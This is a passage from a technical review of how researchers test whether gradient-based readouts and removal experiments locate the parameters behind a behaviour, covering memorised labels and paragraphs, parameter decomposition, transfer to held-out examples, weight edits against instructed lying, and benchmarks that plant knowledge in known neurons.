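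To show that weights belong to a behaviour, researchers need to show that removing them spares other behaviours. Datta and colleagues chose weights separately for each benchmark, so a natural test is to remove the weights chosen for mathematics and measure programming, then do the reverse. If both abilities collapse each time, removing the weights damages the model generally. The reported symptoms and the concentration of the chosen weights in the last layers on every task suggest such general damage, although different tasks could still select different weights within those layers. After removal of the lowest-scoring weights, Qwen3-4B answered the question about Greg fluently but divided the money among his three siblings and left him out. This hints at narrower damage, but a single answer is too little evidence for a conclusion. The partial fall in sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues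 measured, after excluding weights that seemed important for other tasks, is better evidence of a link to one behaviour than total collapse.

### Removing memorised labels

Memorisation suits removal tests because researchers can say exactly which outputs should disappear. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the images in standard datasets random wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them. The researchers trained two convolutional networks and a vision Transformer, and asked whether the memorised labels were stored in particular layers, since earlier work had pointed to the last few layers.

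In every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the images contributed about as much gradient as all the correctly labelled images together, so the gradients did not distinguish any layer from the others. The average gradients of the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions while the network was memorising.

The removal test replaced one layer at a time with a copy from earlier in training. Until epoch 30 of 50, the networks had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. But replacing a layer with a copy from before then usually left the memorised labels intact, including when it was one of the last layers. The layers that did matter were at different depths in different networks, and they also mattered for correctly labelled images.

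In a further test, Maini and colleagues removed only what a layer could have learned from the mislabelled images. They reset the layer to its random starting values, froze the others and retrained it on correctly labelled images alone. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although they were not used in the retraining. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to produce these labels. Retraining the layer is better than leaving it at random starting values because it can then still pass signals forward. The result is harder to interpret when the network does not produce the wrong labels. For one layer of a digit-recognition network, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% during retraining and then ended below 10%, so the outcome depended on which of several possible solutions the retraining reached.

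The results were different at the level of neurons. For each image, the researchers used gradients to find the channel (the output of one filter) that most affected the image's loss relative to the average loss on other images. They set that channel to zero and repeated the process until the prediction changed. They averaged predictions over noisy copies of the image so that the search would not depend on tiny quirks of one input. The prediction changed after an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10% higher after the removals for a mislabelled image than after those for a correctly labelled one.

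Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of neurons, scattered over many layers, hold each memorised label. Their test more directly supports a weaker claim, that removing a few neurons is enough to undo a memorised label. A wrong label has to override everything in the image that supports the right one, so it may be easy to disrupt wherever the network stores it. Comparing the effects of removing the chosen channels and random ones from the same layers would help to show whether the label is stored in a few places or the prediction is just easy to disrupt.

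Example-tied dropout forces memorisation into chosen neurons during training. Some neurons are always active, while others are active only when certain images are in the batch. On CIFAR-10, removing the second group after training cut the share of mislabelled training images that the network assigned their wrong label from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because of ambiguous or unusual images, and accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Removal can therefore work very well when memorisation is concentrated, but ordinary training may not concentrate it in the same way.

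Later work suggests that memorisation is unlikely to occur in the same layers for every task. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) extended the wrong-label approach to 12 language classification tasks and found that the location of memorisation depended on the task. It suggests that disagreements between studies may come from different experimental designs and definitions of memorisation.

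### From memorised labels to memorised paragraphs

The experiments in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* used GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model. The researchers called a 100-token paragraph memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the other 50 exactly. They compared 442 such paragraphs with 12,422 for which the model reproduced at most the first 10 of those 50 tokens. They scored each weight matrix by its largest absolute gradient. Gradients for memorised paragraphs were relatively larger in the lower layers, and the value matrix of one attention head in layer 1 stood out.

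Another experiment changed weights instead of removing them, using 10 training steps to make a memorised paragraph less likely while penalising changes on control paragraphs. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients erased more of the memorised text and disturbed the controls less than changing all the weights. Changing a random 0.1% did not achieve the aim.

This is good evidence that the selected weights are editable, but weak evidence that they store the paragraphs. The optimiser was Adam, which at first moves every weight by roughly the same distance whatever the size of its gradient. Moving the weights with the largest gradients therefore changes the objective most, so they are nearly guaranteed to beat random weights at the start. The controls also had no effect on which weights were selected. Their penalty measures how far the outputs have moved from the original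 model's, so its gradient is zero at the start and it could only affect later steps.

The researchers also tried activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another, and it identified different components. Both results could be correct, since patching changes signals and fine-tuning changes weights.

### Components in place of single weights

A more basic objection to these tests is that single weights, neurons and attention heads may be the wrong things to remove. Suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). This matrix is the sum of one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and another with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first part alone produces the output (4, 4) on the input (1, 1), and the second part alone produces the output (2, −2) on the input (1, −1). Removing the weight in the top right corner changes both outputs,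 because every weight belongs to both parts. Removing the second part reduces the output on (1, −1) to zero and leaves the output on (1, 1) unchanged.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, search for such parts automatically. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ + a small remainder.

Each term, called a subcomponent, is a matrix that responds to one input direction, Vᵢ, and writes to one output direction, Uᵢ. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so it can contain many overlapping computations.

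A second network estimates a causal importance, gᵢ, between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. The method multiplies the subcomponent by a mask that can take any value from gᵢ to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must therefore stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or partly on, and the model's output should stay nearly the same in every case. To enforce this, training draws some masks at random and uses gradients to search for others that change the output most. Other terms in the training objective keep the remainder small and the importances low, and discourage subcomponents that are needed on many tokens.

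The requirement covers every combination of masks because switching off all the unneeded subcomponents at once is too easy a test. A decomposition could pass it with a separate subcomponent for each training example, all the others being counted as unneeded. Such a decomposition would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. It would fail if some of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents were turned back on, because they would interfere with the output.

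Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The last column of the table gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents that remain on | Loss on validation text | Training recovered (%) |
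|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82 |
| Unneeded ones partly off at random | 2.84 | 27 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8 |

The last column shows that the needed subcomponents alone leave out much of what the model learned, even though the losses are close. The search for damaging masks is a harder test. After 20 steps, the output's KL divergence from the original, a measure of difference that is 0 for identical predictions, was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. The researchers argue that complete robustness may be undesirable, since an extensive search can exploit interference that would almost never arise in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

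Individual removals had far more specific effects than the collapse in Datta and colleagues' experiments. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Removing a single subcomponent in the last attention layer made "his" the most likely word. After "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents together lowered this to 0.046, and the probability moved to other closing symbols. The model had lost only the information about which closing symbol to use.

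The method also found computations that span several attention heads. In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing the query-side subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing others had little effect. Removing one head at a time would have divided this computation among several units.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection about units, at least for a small model, but it doesn't remove the problem of fragile parameters. In the bracket example, removing every needed subcomponent except one from the output of the last attention layer lowered the probability of ">" only to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed performance, probably because it sets the typical size of the layer's signals. Replacing its output with the mean, rather than zero, would help show whether the model needs anything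 else from it.

Readouts from single examples can also use these subcomponents. The first-order estimate of how removing a whole subcomponent changes the loss is minus the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the loss's derivative with respect to the corresponding weight. But finding the subcomponents requires a separate large training run, and Bushnaq and colleagues have so far applied this version only to small models.

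### When another parameter does the same work

Removing one parameter can have no effect because another has the same function, as with the two neurons that carried the same signal. The gradient can miss their importance for the same reason. Suppose each neuron sends a signal of 1 and the output is their sum, capped at 1. A small change to either signal leaves the sum above the cap, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. If a readout scores both neurons at zero and the removal test also finds no effect, the two results together still don't show that the neurons are unimportant.

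Scaling both signals up from zero together avoids this problem. The output rises until the signals reach half their full values, and averaging the gradient along the way gives each neuron half the credit. This version of integrated gradients can therefore reveal groups of neurons that removing one neuron at a time would miss.

Subcomponents in real networks often overlap only partly, and then how redundant they seem depends on the measure. In the bracket example, removing one subcomponent lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, and removing the other lowered it to 0.243. These falls add up to 0.693, more than the 0.501 fall from removing both, which makes the two look redundant. Measured by loss, the separate rises of 1.24 and 0.81 add up to 2.05, less than the 2.48 rise from removing both. Probability can't fall below zero, so its fall understates the effect of the second removal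 when the first has already taken away most of it.

Keeping the selected parameters and removing the rest, as Eichin and colleagues did when they pruned an image network, tests instead whether the selected set is sufficient, but it can miss backups and parameters that suppress competing outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895 when everything else was off. When a search for damaging masks could turn other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a set of 150 subcomponents, the probability after a search of the same length was 0.443. The six subcomponents were enough to produce the word only because the rest of the model was off, including pathways that favour other words.

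Testing every combination of subcomponents is impossible. 10,000 subcomponents already form about 50 million pairs, and most possible groups are much larger. A gradient-guided search for damaging combinations is a more thorough test than random removal, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition would have looked moderately robust after 20 search steps, but a 160-step search showed that it was not robust at all.

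## Evidence from held-out examples

A removal test provides stronger evidence if parameters chosen from one photograph or one kind of prompt also matter for others, as the sycophancy weights did in Shapira and colleagues' tests on new questions. But success on held-out data doesn't always show which parameters are responsible.

### From one misclassified photograph to others

In an early experiment, Levin and colleagues studied ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet photographs. For each validation photograph that the network misclassified, they set the most salient filters, those with the highest standardised gradients, to zero. Zeroing the top 100 lowered the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters and no effect for the least salient ones. The share of these photographs that the network then classified correctly peaked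 at 12%, with about 30 filters zeroed. Because the researchers chose and tested the filters on the same photograph, the experiment can't show whether those filters matter for any other photograph.

Levin and colleagues next compared photographs by their profiles. A photograph's profile is its list of standardised scores, one for each filter, and two photographs are neighbours if their profiles point in similar directions. They found the ten nearest neighbours of 10,000 misclassified photographs and of 10,000 correctly classified ones. Among the neighbours of misclassified photographs, 10.8% were correctly classified, compared with 89.0% among the neighbours of correctly classified photographs.

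The size of the error could explain most of this difference. When the network fits a photograph well, the photograph's gradients are all close to zero, so its standardised score for each filter is roughly minus the filter's mean divided by the filter's standard deviation. Well-fitted photographs therefore have nearly the same profile whatever they show. Misclassified photographs have larger gradients, so their profiles tend to point the other way.

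The kind of mistake that neighbours share is more informative. In the earlier example of the Great Pyrenees and the kuvasz, the model could mistake either breed for the other. In another group, of beagles and basset hounds, the photos were taken from a high angle or left out the dog's legs, which hid a major difference between the breeds.

The labels account for part of this similarity. The error that backpropagation sends into the network is positive at the predicted class and negative at the true class, so two photographs with the same true and predicted classes start with similar errors. Exchanging the two classes reverses the signs, which the profile ignores. The labels can't explain the shared camera angle, so the profiles probably also reflect what is in the photographs, but the evidence for that is a few illustrations. Levin and colleagues also searched for neighbours using the network's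 internal features instead of gradients. Those neighbours looked more alike, but the network classified most of them correctly. The comparison gives gradients an advantage, because they are computed using the true label and the features aren't.

In the strongest of these experiments, the researchers took one step of gradient descent on a single misclassified photograph, changing only the salient filters. They then tested the network on that photograph's ten nearest neighbours among the misclassified photographs in ImageNet-v2, a test set that other researchers had collected separately. They repeated this for more than 10,000 misclassified photographs. For comparison, they also tried updating random filters, the least salient filters, and the whole network. They scaled up the gradients of the random and least salient filters to match the size of the salient filters' gradients, because otherwise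 the salient filters could have done better just because they changed more.

Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of all filters, corrected as many of the original photographs as updating the whole network. This is a weak test, as it was for the memorised paragraphs, because it inherently favours parameters with large gradients. The neighbours are a better test, and the salient filters corrected significantly more of those photographs too than the random or least salient filters did. The paper shows the neighbours' correction rates only as curves, on an axis marked up to 30%, so most neighbours evidently stayed wrong. Neighbours with the reverse confusion probably lowered the rate, since a step that favours Great Pyrenees over kuvasz is the opposite of the right correction for them.

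This is good evidence that changes to the chosen filters can carry over to related mistakes, but it is less clear that those filters had been malfunctioning. A general shift towards answering "Great Pyrenees" would correct many of the same neighbours while making some correct answers for kuvaszes wrong. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that their tuning introduced new errors. A useful comparison would be misclassified photographs with the same pair of labels but dissimilar profiles. If they improved just as much, the profiles would have added no information beyond the labels.

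Salient filters can also help find parts of an image that affect predictions on other images. The network misclassified one photograph of a great white shark as a killer whale, with 78% confidence. The researchers traced the ten most salient filters back to the pixels that raised their scores, which included a seal and a boat. Covering both corrected the prediction. When the researchers pasted the seal and boat onto 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. They did not test these photographs with the ten filters removed, so the seal and boat may have affected those predictions through other filters.

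### Weights chosen from one format of instruction

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more systematically in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*. They wanted language models to stop obeying orders to lie. Their score doesn't use gradients, so it isn't a readout in the sense used so far, but their test also addresses whether the chosen weights matter for other examples.

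The method begins with pairs of prompts about the same question, one ordering a false answer and the other a truthful one. The model reads each prompt, and the researchers record the activity of every input channel, which is one of the numbers that a weight matrix receives. A channel's activity on a prompt is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the tokens. Let Fⱼ be the average activity of channel j on the prompts that order a lie, and Tⱼ its average on the truthful ones. The weight from channel j to output i then gets the score

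|Wᵢⱼ| × (vFⱼ − (1 − v)Tⱼ), with v = r/(1 + r).

The score is positive only if Fⱼ is greater than Tⱼ/r. At the default r of 0.37, the channel must be more than about 2.7 times as active when the model is told to lie. If Fⱼ is 30 and Tⱼ is 10, the bracket is about 0.8, so a weight of 0.5 scores 0.4 and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.08. If Fⱼ is only 20, the bracket is negative, and so is the score of every weight on that channel. The method then shrinks, deletes or reverses the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix. A channel can be active without affecting the answer, so we need the edit to test whether the behaviour depends on the chosen weights.

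For the transfer study, the researchers wrote 1,302 general-knowledge facts in seven formats. Three formats put the instruction to lie in the system prompt, the user's message or a retrieved document. Three others asked for a multiple-choice answer, a one-word true-or-false answer or a paragraph, and the seventh was a conversation that already contained an answer. The researchers chose weights using 200 prompt pairs in one format, set those weights to zero, and tested the model on all seven formats. The final test used 332 facts, and neither these facts nor the wordings of their instructions had appeared in the prompts used to choose the weights.

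The researchers compared the edit with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal signals while it runs. The table shows how often the models answered honestly when ordered to lie, averaged over single-turn formats other than the one used to choose the weights or build the steering vector. The last column shows how much the edit's single-turn average varied with the format used to choose the weights.

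| Model | Unedited (%) | Chosen weights removed (%) | Steering (%) | Unedited, told to be truthful (%) | Range for the edit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 72.9 | 94.6 | 90.5 | 97.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 | 97.0 | 63.5 | 96.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3 | 97.9 | 93.7 | 98.5 | 1.3 |
| Falcon3-3B | 84.7 | 93.6 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 2.7 |

The format therefore made little difference to the edit, whose average varied by at most 4.1 points on any model. Llama is the most convincing case, because before the edit it usually obeyed the order to lie, and afterwards it almost never did. The results of steering varied by 29.5 points on Llama, but on Phi they varied slightly less than those of the edit. Steering changed one layer and the edit changed many, so the comparison doesn't show that it is better to change weights than internal signals.

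The edit transferred less reliably to conversations that already contained a false answer. Averaged over all seven formats used to choose the weights, honesty in these conversations rose by about 69 points on Llama, to 90.3%, and by about 26 points on Qwen, to 86.5%. But it fell from 68.0% to 66.2% on Phi and from 58.4% to 51.3% on Falcon. Perhaps these two models can repeat an earlier false answer without using the weights that make them follow the original instruction.

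### The same effect from different weights

Seven formats led to edits that worked about equally well, although the weights they selected were only partly the same. Among weights with positive scores, the sets chosen from different formats overlapped by 18% to 65%. The correlation between this overlap and how well an edit transferred was only 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the model.

Overlap could still matter despite the weak correlation. Most transfer rates were close to 95%, where a test with 332 facts has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so much of the remaining variation could be noise, which overlap can't predict. The extreme cases are clearer evidence. The sets chosen from retrieved documents differed most from the others, but the sets chosen from multi-turn conversations had the weakest transfer. Even the worst combination of two different formats, with a single-turn test, gave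 80.9% honest answers.

Removing different weights can have the same effect if the weights belong to the same chain of computation. In the earlier network that computes b × max(0, ax), setting either a or b to zero makes the output zero on every input. In a language model, an order to lie probably affects the answer through several layers, and interrupting any one of them could be enough to block the effect.

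Another possible explanation is that a shared core of weights produces the whole effect. We could distinguish these explanations by removing only the weights that two sets share, and then only the weights they don't share. Some of the disagreement between formats is also probably selection noise, as it was for the sycophancy weights. In the main experiments, two sets chosen from different groups of 25 prompts shared only 49% to 58% of their positive-score weights. The format study used 200 pairs, so its selection should be more stable.

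A high overlap can be just as misleading. As a control, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose weights using truthful paraphrases instead of explicit orders to lie. This control set contained 91% of the weights chosen using the orders to lie. Removing the control set raised the rate of lying by 0.1 points on average over five models, while removing the original set lowered it by 13.5 points.

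The 4% quota explains how this can happen. In the main experiments, only 0.1% to 0.8% of all weights were on channels with enough contrast to score above zero. The method filled the rest of the quota with filler, mostly weights close to zero, whose removal changes little. On a benchmark of instructed deception, removing only the positive-score weights gave 85.0% honest answers, the same as removing the full set. Removing only the filler gave 65.1%, close to the rate for the unedited models. Two sets can therefore share nearly all their weights but differ in the few that substantially affect the model's behavior.

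So the transfer results are strong evidence of a removal effect and weak evidence that lying has a unique location. They also don't show that the chosen weights are specific to lying. In the main experiments, the edit made four models 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, such as a line for a character in a story. On Llama, editing weights chosen to reduce sexist answers also made the model more honest when ordered to lie, although no prompts about lying were used to choose them. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that the method partly removes machinery that the models use for different kinds of orders. A held-out test should therefore include examples where the behaviour should stay the same.

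### Gradient dispersion and the gap on new data

Gradients can also help predict performance on held-out data without identifying parameters to remove. During fine-tuning, a network's accuracy on training examples often keeps rising after its accuracy on validation examples has levelled off. In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li and colleagues ask whether the training examples' gradients alone can track this growing gap.

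They start with the gradient allocation of each training example, which is the share of the gradient that falls on each parameter:

share of a parameter = size of its derivative / total size of all the example's derivatives.

An example with derivatives (−3, 1) has the allocation (0.75, 0.25), and one with derivatives (2, 2) has (0.5, 0.5). The dispersion is the average squared distance between the examples' allocations and their mean. Here the mean is (0.625, 0.375) and the dispersion is about 0.031. Shrinking the second example's derivatives to (0.02, 0.02) would leave its allocation unchanged, so fitting an example better doesn't by itself alter the dispersion. The allocation also ignores signs, so two examples that push the same parameters in opposite directions can have identical allocations.

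Li and colleagues explain why dispersion might grow with a model in which each allocation has two sources:

allocation of example i = (1 − λ)u + λvᵢ.

All examples share the pattern u, and vᵢ is the pattern specific to example i. The weight λ is the fraction of the remaining reducible loss that the network can reduce only through narrow features, which help few examples. If the example-specific patterns have variance σ², the dispersion is λ²σ².

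Training should reduce the shared part of the loss first, because many examples push in the same direction. Suppose the shared part falls from 9 to 1 while the narrow part falls from 1 to 0.5. Then λ rises from 0.1 to 0.33, and if σ² stays the same, the dispersion rises about elevenfold even though both parts have shrunk. The gap between training and validation accuracy should grow at the same time, because narrow features help training examples more than validation examples. However, a larger σ² could also raise the dispersion, so a rise in dispersion doesn't establish that λ has increased.

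The researchers tested the idea on artificial data in which they controlled how much of each example was private. Some features were common to a whole class, some to smaller groups, and some to a single example. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network on about 1,843 examples and held out about 205 for validation, with five runs at each setting.

| Private share of the features | Final accuracy gap | Average correlation of dispersion with the gap |
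|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.185 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.331 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.527 | 0.97 |

This design makes a growing gap almost inevitable, because a feature specific to one training example can't help with a validation example. Dispersion also rose with the gap in all 15 runs, which is a more useful result.

The researchers then fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs for each combination. In all 90 runs, the dispersion across 128 training examples was positively correlated with the accuracy gap. This alone is weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. After the researchers removed a linear time trend from both, the correlation was still positive in 89 runs and averaged 0.77. It was positive in 82 runs and averaged 0.47 with a quadratic trend removed, and was positive in 79 runs and averaged 0.44 with a logarithmic trend removed.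 Changes in the two quantities over single epochs also tended to move together in 85 of the 90 runs. A common trend therefore explains much of the original correlation, but probably not all of it.

The 90 runs are not fully independent, because they repeat 18 combinations of model and task. The researchers had also chosen the number of layers to monitor by picking the one that gave the strongest association on one of the six tasks, though in separate short runs. The average association stayed positive when they varied the number of layers. It was weaker, at about 0.41, in 20 runs with an image network.

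The readout tracks a gap on held-out data, but it can't show which weights cause the gap. Reordering the parameters in the same way for every example would leave the dispersion unchanged. We could split the dispersion into one term per parameter, measuring how much that parameter's share varies between examples, but a large term would show only that the examples differ at that parameter. To test whether the parameters with large terms cause the gap, we would have to freeze or reset them, do the same to other parameters for comparison, and measure the gap again on new examples.

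Li and colleagues intervened on the gradients during training, using the artificial data. They pulled the size of each example's derivatives towards the batch average and kept the signs. At full strength, starting this at the beginning of training changed the accuracy gap by a median of −0.5 points after 150 updates. Starting it once training accuracy had reached 87.5% changed the gap by −11.8 points. This fits the idea that differences between examples matter more late in training.

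But the gap shrank because training accuracy fell more than validation accuracy (by 5.4 points versus 1.0 in a repeated version of the experiment). Anything that slows fitting to the training data, such as a lower learning rate, might have a similar effect. The intervention also acted on many parameters together, so we can't tell which of them were responsible.

### Finding wrong labels with a leave-one-out average

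In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li and colleagues use the same allocations to look for individual training examples whose wrong labels the network has already learned to reproduce. Once the network fits a wrong label, the example's loss and the overall size of its gradient become small, much like those of a correctly labeled example, but its allocation can still be unusual. In a linear layer, the gradient is the error times the input, so a cat labeled "dog" combines inputs typical of a cat with errors typical of the label "dog", and its allocation resembles neither the average cat's nor the average dog's.

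The audit first averages the allocations of the examples with each label. An example's margin is the cosine similarity between its allocation and the average for its own label, minus its highest similarity to the average for any other class. The audit then relabels the example as the nearest other class and recomputes its gradient and margin. If the new margin is larger, the audit flags the original label as wrong and proposes the other class.

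The audit leaves each example out of the average for its own label. Otherwise, the audit would partly compare the example with itself, which would favour the existing label and hide labelling mistakes. Suppose a class contains 50 examples whose allocations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.2 between every pair. An example's similarity to the class average is 0.46 if the average includes it and 0.43 if not. With 500 examples, the difference is less than 0.004, so leaving the example out matters most for small classes.

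This is a weaker separation than a true held-out set provides, because the network trained on the example. That is unavoidable when checking the training data. The researchers used the true labels only to measure the audit's accuracy.

They tested the audit on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two sets of photographs labeled by human annotators. In the versions below, 40.2% of the labels were wrong, and the networks had learned to reproduce 99% to 100% of the wrong ones.

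| Data | Network | Share of wrong labels that the audit flagged (%) | Share of flagged labels that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | ViT-S | 72 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10N | ConvNeXt-T | 61 | 98 |
| CIFAR-100N | ViT-S | 45 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100N | ConvNeXt-T | 31 | 94 |

On this version of CIFAR-10N, the allocation margin separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, while the loss, the gradient size and a one-checkpoint version of TracIn reached only 0.73 to 0.76. The audit's flags are therefore very reliable, but the audit misses many errors, especially with 100 classes. Its precision stays high even when fewer labels are wrong. For ViT-S on CIFAR-10 images, at least 93% of the flagged labels were wrong at label error rates from 8% to 58%.

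The audit underestimates how many labels are wrong because it misses some errors. The share of labels it flags equals the true error rate times recall divided by precision. For ViT-S on CIFAR-10N, this is 40.2% × 0.72/0.97, or about 30%.

Retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy on new images in all 22 image settings with wrong labels, by 11.6 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by no more than two points. This is strong evidence that the audit finds harmful examples, but it doesn't test whether the parameters with the largest shares matter for a class. In the original two-weight example, w₁ and w₂ each receive half of the gradient allocation, but removing w₂ has no effect because it is already zero.

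## Evidence from knowledge planted in known parameters

A person can check a label that an audit flags as wrong by looking at the photograph, but there is no similar way to check which weights of an ordinary language model hold a particular phone number. Training could have changed every weight a little, and the finished model contains no record of which changes made the number retrievable. We therefore have no known correct answer against which to test a readout meant to find those weights.

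Boglioni and colleagues argue that it is circular to evaluate attribution methods by treating the weights that a trusted method picks as the correct ones. If two methods both favour early layers because gradients there are large, their agreement will seem to confirm both. A better method would score lower wherever it avoided the trusted method's mistakes.

The solution is to choose the location before the model sees the data. Researchers pick a set of parameters, usually at random, let the new data update only those, and check whether a method finds them. This mainly tests for training contribution, because only the chosen parameters can change in direct response to the data.

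### How a mask controls where learning happens

The simplest way to plant something is to freeze every other parameter. This works for adding one fact to a finished model, but then the rest of the model can't learn anything at the same time. A more flexible way is to let the permitted parameters depend on the example:

update of θᵢ from an example = −(learning rate) × mᵢ × gᵢ.

The mask mᵢ is 1 if this example may change the parameter and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two-weight model has weights (2, 0) and trains on the example with inputs (1, 1) and target 3, with a mask that allows only w₂ to change. Both derivatives are −1, but at a learning rate of 0.5 only w₂ changes, from 0 to 0.5. The model still uses both weights to compute its output, so training adjusts w₂ to supply only the part of the target that w₁ doesn't.

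*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) applied masks of this kind to the gradients of a few layers' outputs. In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. The masks let images of 0 to 4 train only the first half of the code and images of 5 to 9 only the second. A separate decoder that received just the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The masks had therefore kept most of the information in the intended half, with some help from a penalty that kept the code's values small.

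### One new sentence in a random set of neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made the first systematic comparison of localization methods on language models. Their INJ benchmark plants 156 sentences, each in a fresh copy of the model. The sentences define things that became well known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus, and the models' training data is older than that. Each neuron in an MLP layer produces a number hᵢ, which the layer multiplies by a column of weights vᵢ, and the layer's output is the sum of these products. For each sentence, the researchers chose 1% or 0.1% of the columns at random and fine-tuned only those until the loss fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for the correct tokens.

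They then used five methods to look for the neurons whose columns they had changed:

- Zero-Out removes neurons one at a time and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises.
- Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's output by the length of its column.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient while all the neurons in a layer go from zero to their actual values together.
- Slimming multiplies each neuron by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, then trains these numbers to keep the loss on the sentence low with as few neurons as possible.
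- Hard Concrete does the same but pushes the numbers close to 0 or 1.

The table shows the percentage of planted neurons that each method found when the sentence was planted in 0.1% of the neurons and the method picked the top 0.1% in each layer.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia (2.8B) | Pythia (6.9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
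| Zero-Out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

These are good results. Each method picks as many neurons as the researchers planted, so its precision equals its recall. In the largest model, which has more than 500,000 neurons, Hard Concrete found about 240 of the roughly 520 planted ones. Picking five times as many neurons raised its recall to 82.3%, but only about one in six of those picked had been planted.

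Chang and colleagues think that Slimming and Hard Concrete do best because they evaluate many neurons together, while the other methods score each neuron separately. Zero-Out's results support this explanation. Zero-Out measures the exact effect of removing each neuron, yet in GPT2-XL it found far fewer planted neurons than Slimming. Slimming takes about 12 seconds per passage, whereas Zero-Out would take 8.5 hours for one passage on the largest model.

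The results also depend on ranking neurons only against others in the same layer. When integrated gradients ranked all the neurons of GPT2-XL together, the share it found fell from 13.8% to 2.5%, because its scores were larger in the bottom layers. Levin and colleagues had to standardise their filters' gradients for a similar reason.

### Passages that the models had already memorised

The DEL benchmark uses text that models memorised during ordinary training, so the parameters that store it are not known in advance. Chang and colleagues collected 505 such passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT2-XL. The GPT2-XL passages include poems, addresses, software licences and the digits of pi. For each passage, they removed the neurons that a method had picked and measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The other memorised passages served as controls.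 The table gives the results for the larger Pythia model after they removed 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

| Method | Fall in accuracy on the target passage (points) | Fall on other memorised passages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.1 |

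The two benchmarks rank the five methods in only roughly the same order, although Chang and colleagues report that the order is the same. In the INJ table, Activations beats integrated gradients on both Pythia models, but it never does so in DEL. The firmer result is that Slimming and Hard Concrete beat integrated gradients on both benchmarks, with a statistically significant difference in nearly every comparison. Since INJ concerns where training put something and DEL concerns what the model needs, this is some evidence that training contribution and removal effect identify similar neurons here. But Slimming and Hard Concrete have an advantage on DEL, because they learn which neurons a passage can do without, which is close to what DEL measures.

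The methods' ranking also changes if we account for damage to other passages. In the table, integrated gradients removes 6.6 points of accuracy from the target for each point it removes from the others, while Hard Concrete removes 3.9. INJ can't measure this because each model contains only one planted sentence.

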